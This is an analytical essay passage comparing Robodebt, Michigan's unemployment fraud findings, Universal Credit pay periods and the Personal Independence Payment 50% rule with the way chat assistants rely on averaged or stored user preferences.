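Deanna Amato brought the case that ended the practice. According to Victoria Legal Aid's *Explainer* (2019), she found out about her debt when Centrelink took her whole tax refund of A$1,709.87. Centrelink had sent eight letters to her old address, which she had no duty to update because she was no longer receiving benefits.

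The debt concerned the financial year from July 2011 to June 2012. Amato worked full time until she began studying in February, then switched to casual work for the same employer, according to her lawyers at Victoria Legal Aid (*An in-depth look at our robo-debt test case*, 2020). She received a student payment for six fortnights between April and June. The yearly average included her full-time wages, so it overstated her income in those six fortnights almost fourfold. Centrelink claimed about A$3,000 (her lawyers give both A$2,754 and A$3,215) and added a 10% penalty because she hadn't responded.

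After she went to court, Centrelink obtained her payslips and found that it had overpaid her by A$1.48. Documents released after a later request showed that, by Centrelink's own calculations, it had underpaid her by just over A$480. In another test case, Madeleine Masterton's debt fell from A$3,725 to A$603 within a week of her application, then to nothing once Centrelink stopped averaging.

In November 2019 the Federal Court declared, with the government's agreement, that the demand for payment from Amato was not valid. According to the reasoning attached to its orders, the conclusion that she owed a debt was irrational because the calculation assumed, without evidence, that she had earned her yearly income in equal amounts. Her own fortnightly reports to Centrelink were evidence against this. The reasoning did not extend to a general objection to averages. Two months before the declaration,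 the government's Solicitor-General had advised that averaged figures could support a debt only alongside evidence of a steady income over exactly matching periods.

### How common irregular incomes were

Lawyers chose Amato's case because it showed the problem clearly, so it may not be typical. The social policy researcher Peter Whiteford analysed government data for the Royal Commission to see how many recipients could have had the steady income that averaging assumed. In his summary on Austaxpolicy, he reports that among recipients with earnings, income was stable over the year for fewer than 3% on youth payments, about 5% on the main unemployment and student payments, and 5% to 10% on parenting payments.

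More than 90% of the people with variable incomes had periods when they earned over A$100 a fortnight more or less than their own average, and more than 80% had periods when the difference was over A$200. Many people also needed benefits for only part of the year. About 783,000 people were receiving the main unemployment payment at the start of the 2015–16 financial year, but nearly 1.2 million received it at some point that year. Whiteford describes receiving benefits as a short-term and sometimes recurring experience for many people, so their need is episodic.

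### Refunds and compensation

According to *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), a Federal Court of Australia judgment in a class action over the scheme, the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people. It refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 of them and cancelled the remaining debts. The debts had no proper legal basis, but some recipients had probably been overpaid. The sums don't show how much people actually owed, because the government cancelled the debts instead of recalculating each one.

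People lost more than money. The Commission heard of families who received debt notices at Christmas, and knew of several people with alleged debts who had died by suicide. A first settlement of A$112 million didn't take account of what the Commission later uncovered. In June 2026 a judge approved a second one worth A$548.5 million, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). About 125,000 claimants will share A$475 million of it, or A$3,800 each on average. In September, AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reported that the money was due before the end of the year. (Caulfield (2026), in *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout*, reported that the company that funded the lawsuit was challenging a decision to halve its A$71 million commission.)

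Parliament also had to stop the compensation from reducing people's current benefits, because a lump sum for something that happened years ago could have counted as income when it arrived. An Act that became law on 18 September exempts the payments from the income tests for those benefits, as OPAX's *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026* (2026) records.

### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan made a similar mistake with unemployment benefits and accused people of fraud as a result. Between October 2013 and August 2015, the state's software identified suspected fraud and imposed penalties, often without any staff involvement. Officials reviewed 22,427 of the software's fraud findings and concluded that 20,965 (93%) were wrong, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017).

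That figure covers every kind of error. The evidence on averaging comes from a later group of about 28,000 cases that the computer had identified but staff had also handled. By May 2017 officials had reviewed 14,454 of these and reversed 6,872, or 47.5%, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). In 72% of the reversals, or about 4,950 cases, the agency had "originally averaged wages over an entire quarter, which led to a fraud finding". These made up about a third of the cases reviewed.

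Suppose a woman earns US$1,000 a week for the first six weeks of a 13-week quarter, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other seven. Averaging her earnings over the quarter assigns her about US$460 for every week, so she appears to have worked throughout her claim and hidden it.

A reversal didn't prove that the claimant had done nothing wrong. The US Department of Labor had ruled out averaged wages as proof that someone worked in a particular week, so Michigan dropped findings based on them unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown, which employers often didn't. The agency's final review also suggests that averaging caused a smaller share of the errors overall. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (August 2017) reports reversal rates of 85% for 40,195 cases that the computer had decided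 alone and 44% for 22,589 that had gone to an investigator. According to the agency, people in most of the reversed cases had received money they weren't entitled to but hadn't intended fraud.

Investigators may have received different kinds of cases from those the computer decided alone, so the gap between 85% and 44% doesn't measure how much they helped. But a reversal rate of 44% shows that adding a person is a weak safeguard if she works from the same averaged figure.

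### Paydays that cross a boundary

The United Kingdom's Universal Credit, a benefit for people on low incomes in and out of work, uses monthly assessment periods that start on a fixed date for each claimant. The system counts wages in the period when they arrive. Danielle Johnson and three other single mothers had monthly paydays close to the boundary between two periods. When a payday fell on a weekend or public holiday, their employers paid early, so two months' wages counted in one period and none in the next.

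This cost the women money because parents could earn a certain amount each month before their benefit fell. Suppose the allowance is £200, the benefit falls by 63p for each further pound (the rate at the time), and a mother earns £800 a month. Over two normal months, her benefit falls by $2 \times 0.63 \times (800-200) = £756$. If both wages arrive in the same period, it falls by $0.63 \times (1{,}600-200) = £882$, leaving her £126 worse off for the same work because one month's allowance goes unused.

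In June 2020, in *Secretary of State for Work and Pensions v Johnson*, the Court of Appeal ruled that the government's failure to fix this was irrational. The government changed the rules that November, so that officials can move a monthly wage into the period it belongs to. The change doesn't help people who are paid every four weeks and so have 13 paydays a year. In *Pantellerisco* (2021), the same court upheld the monthly rules against a challenge from a woman paid every four weeks.

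Johnson's problem was almost the reverse of Amato's. Her income was steady, but the system assessed each month separately, so her pay appeared to swing between double and nothing. An average over two months would have given the right answer. The two cases are evidence against using a period that is too long or too short, not against averaging itself.

### Disability on most days

Another British benefit, Personal Independence Payment, helps with the extra costs of disability and has an explicit rule for conditions that come and go. An assessor gives points for difficulty with everyday activities. Under the 2013 regulations, a level of difficulty normally counts if it applies on more than 50% of days in a year made up of the past three months and the next nine. (The government began a review of the whole assessment in 2025, with a report due in autumn 2026.)

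Take the points for moving around, and compare three invented claimants.

| Claimant | Points under the rule | Average of her daily points |
|---|---|---|
| Can walk 50 to 200 metres every day | 4 | 4 |
| Can't walk more than 20 metres on 40% of days, no difficulty on the rest | 0 | 4.8 |
| Can't walk more than 20 metres on 60% of days, no difficulty on the rest | 12 | 7.2 |

The second woman's average level of disability is slightly higher than the first's, but she scores nothing. Here a true average would protect someone with an episodic need much better than the actual rule, which only counts what happens on most days. The woman in the planning example, who is ill on 10% of occasions, would also score nothing for her episodes, however severe they were.

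Judges have softened the rule where the rare event is dangerous. In 2017 the Upper Tribunal, which hears appeals on benefit law, ruled in several epilepsy cases that a person can't do something safely if there is a real possibility of serious harm, even if harm is unlikely on any one day. Someone who might have a seizure in the bath needs supervision at every bath, so she needs help on most days even though she doesn't have seizures on most days. The tribunal kept the 50% test but applied it to days with a serious risk of a seizure instead of days with a seizure.

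### How far the analogy holds

These systems resemble different parts of a chat assistant.

| System | Basis of the decision | Nearest counterpart in an assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Robodebt and Michigan | One person's total, spread evenly over time | A stored profile that overrides what the user says now |
| Universal Credit | Whatever happened between two dates | An estimate of the user's state that mistakes an accident of timing for a real change |
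| Personal Independence Payment | The level of difficulty on most days | A reward based on how often an answer wins and not by how much |

Robodebt is the most famous of these cases, but it is a poor model of pooled preference training. Centrelink averaged Amato's own income record without combining it with anyone else's, and a personal average can mislead even without pooling. The equivalent of pooled training would have been to assume that she earned whatever claimants usually earn in a fortnight, which none of these governments did.

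Robodebt also differs from pooled training in what information was available. In pooled training the rater's state is hidden context, whereas Centrelink had Amato's fortnightly reports and replaced them with the average. An assistant does something similar if a user writes that she has relapsed and it still gives her a full plan because her profile lists a preference for full plans. The tests in *PairPref* and *STALE*, in which models applied stored preferences that didn't fit the situation, therefore resemble Robodebt more closely than anything in the theory of pooling does.

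Robodebt's assumption of a steady income was wrong for at least nine in ten recipients with earnings, whereas the full plan in the planning example is right nine times in ten. So Robodebt also did not sacrifice a rare need to a common one. Gârbacea's claim that a pooled model suits an average user who hardly exists fairly describes Robodebt's imaginary steady earner. Personal Independence Payment is better evidence for the narrower claim that a model can suit most occasions and fail badly on the rest. Its 50% rule switches at the same point as noise-free pooling between two answers, and both ignore severity.

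Errors are also harder to define in most chatbot answers than in benefit decisions. The law fixes what Amato was entitled to each fortnight, so Centrelink could eventually say that it had overpaid her by A$1.48. No law determines whether a woman in a relapse should get one step or a full plan, and even the psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study disagreed about which answers were good. A reversal rate like Michigan's would therefore mean little for most chatbot answers, because it would depend on who reviewed them. But some parts of an answer have a correct value for a given week, such as the deadline for a claim or how much money the user has left.

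A chatbot user can also correct a mistake much more easily than a Robodebt recipient could. She sees the answer at once and can write "just the first step, please" without having to find five-year-old payslips. The best reasons to expect less harm from assistants are this ease of correction and the fact that a chatbot can't seize her tax refund. How much being able to correct mistakes helps depends on whether people do it. The department defended Robodebt by saying recipients had had a chance to correct the figures, but most people in its own pilots never made contact. Many never got the letter, which isn't a problem in a chat window, but others didn't understand what they had to do or couldn't face it.

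Less harmful mistakes are also harder to find. Robodebt sent hundreds of thousands of people written demands for specific sums, which made a class action possible. A woman who gets an unusable plan from a chatbot and closes the chat window leaves nothing that a court or journalist could count. The lack of a comparable chatbot scandal is therefore weak evidence that chatbots serve people well in rare states.

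### Matching the period

The right period depends on what the person is asking. Suppose the woman who earned A$26,000 has an assistant that stores her yearly income. If she asks what rent she can afford, her average of A$1,000 a fortnight is a sensible starting point. If she asks for a food budget in a fortnight when she has no pay or savings, that average is still accurate but useless, because she is asking about that fortnight rather than the year.

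Benefit law can specify the fortnight in advance, but an assistant rarely knows how long a relapse will last. It can still date its notes and record what a user usually needs separately from what they need this week. Johnson's case shows why it should not react to every change, since one unusually short message may reveal as little about a user's state as an early payday did about her income.

Centrelink can mark a person's file to show that she is vulnerable. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that these markers not expire automatically, and that staff remove one only when the person or some evidence confirms that the vulnerability has ended. Methods that steadily discount old data let information about a need fade without that confirmation. For an episodic need, the assistant would have to go further than the Commission recommended, keeping its note about the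 need after the episode ends and checking whether it applies today.

### Who has to prove what

An assistant can treat a user's profile as officials treated a mismatch before Robodebt, as a starting point, and set it aside as soon as the conversation contains evidence against it. The assistant shouldn't take silence for agreement, and developers shouldn't take a lack of complaints for satisfaction. Explicit answers can also mislead, as they did when people confirmed their yearly income under Robodebt. A user who tells an assistant in a good week that she likes detailed plans hasn't said that she wants them during a relapse.

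A government needs strong evidence before it takes someone's money, because a mistake can ruin that person. This makes it very hard to justify raising a debt from an average. The planning example requires much less evidence, because wrongly withholding a single step would harm the woman so much more than wrongly offering it that even a small chance of an episode justifies the offer. In both cases, the standard of proof should depend on the harm each mistake would do.

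### Appeals that change the rule

The Commission recommended that people affected by automated decisions have a clear path to review and a plain explanation of how the process works. It also recommended that agencies publish their rules and algorithms for independent experts to examine, and give people ample opportunity to challenge a debt before collection starts. The government accepted 56 of the 57 recommendations in full or in principle, according to Services Australia's *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

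Robodebt shows why a right of appeal isn't enough. Only 1.1% of its debts went through a formal internal review, and many of the reviewing officers just averaged the person's income again. An outside tribunal did overturn debts because an average alone couldn't prove them. The department corrected those cases but kept averaging everyone else's income, which was easier to do because the tribunal didn't publish the decisions. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, examined the system in 2017. He concluded that it raised accurate debts based on the available information, but his report didn't address whether the law allowed averaging. Ministers then used the report to defend the system for two more years.

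Correcting a chatbot has the same limitation. When the woman asks for a shorter plan, she fixes one reply. If the assistant stores her correction and lets her see and edit what it has stored, she may also fix the replies she gets later. Neither changes the reward that led to the full plan, so the next person in a relapse will have to make the same correction. To change it, the developer would have to collect such corrections, notice that they come disproportionately from people in bad weeks, and use them in training. An outside auditor would need the same records and would have to check whether the answers suited people's needs in the week they asked.
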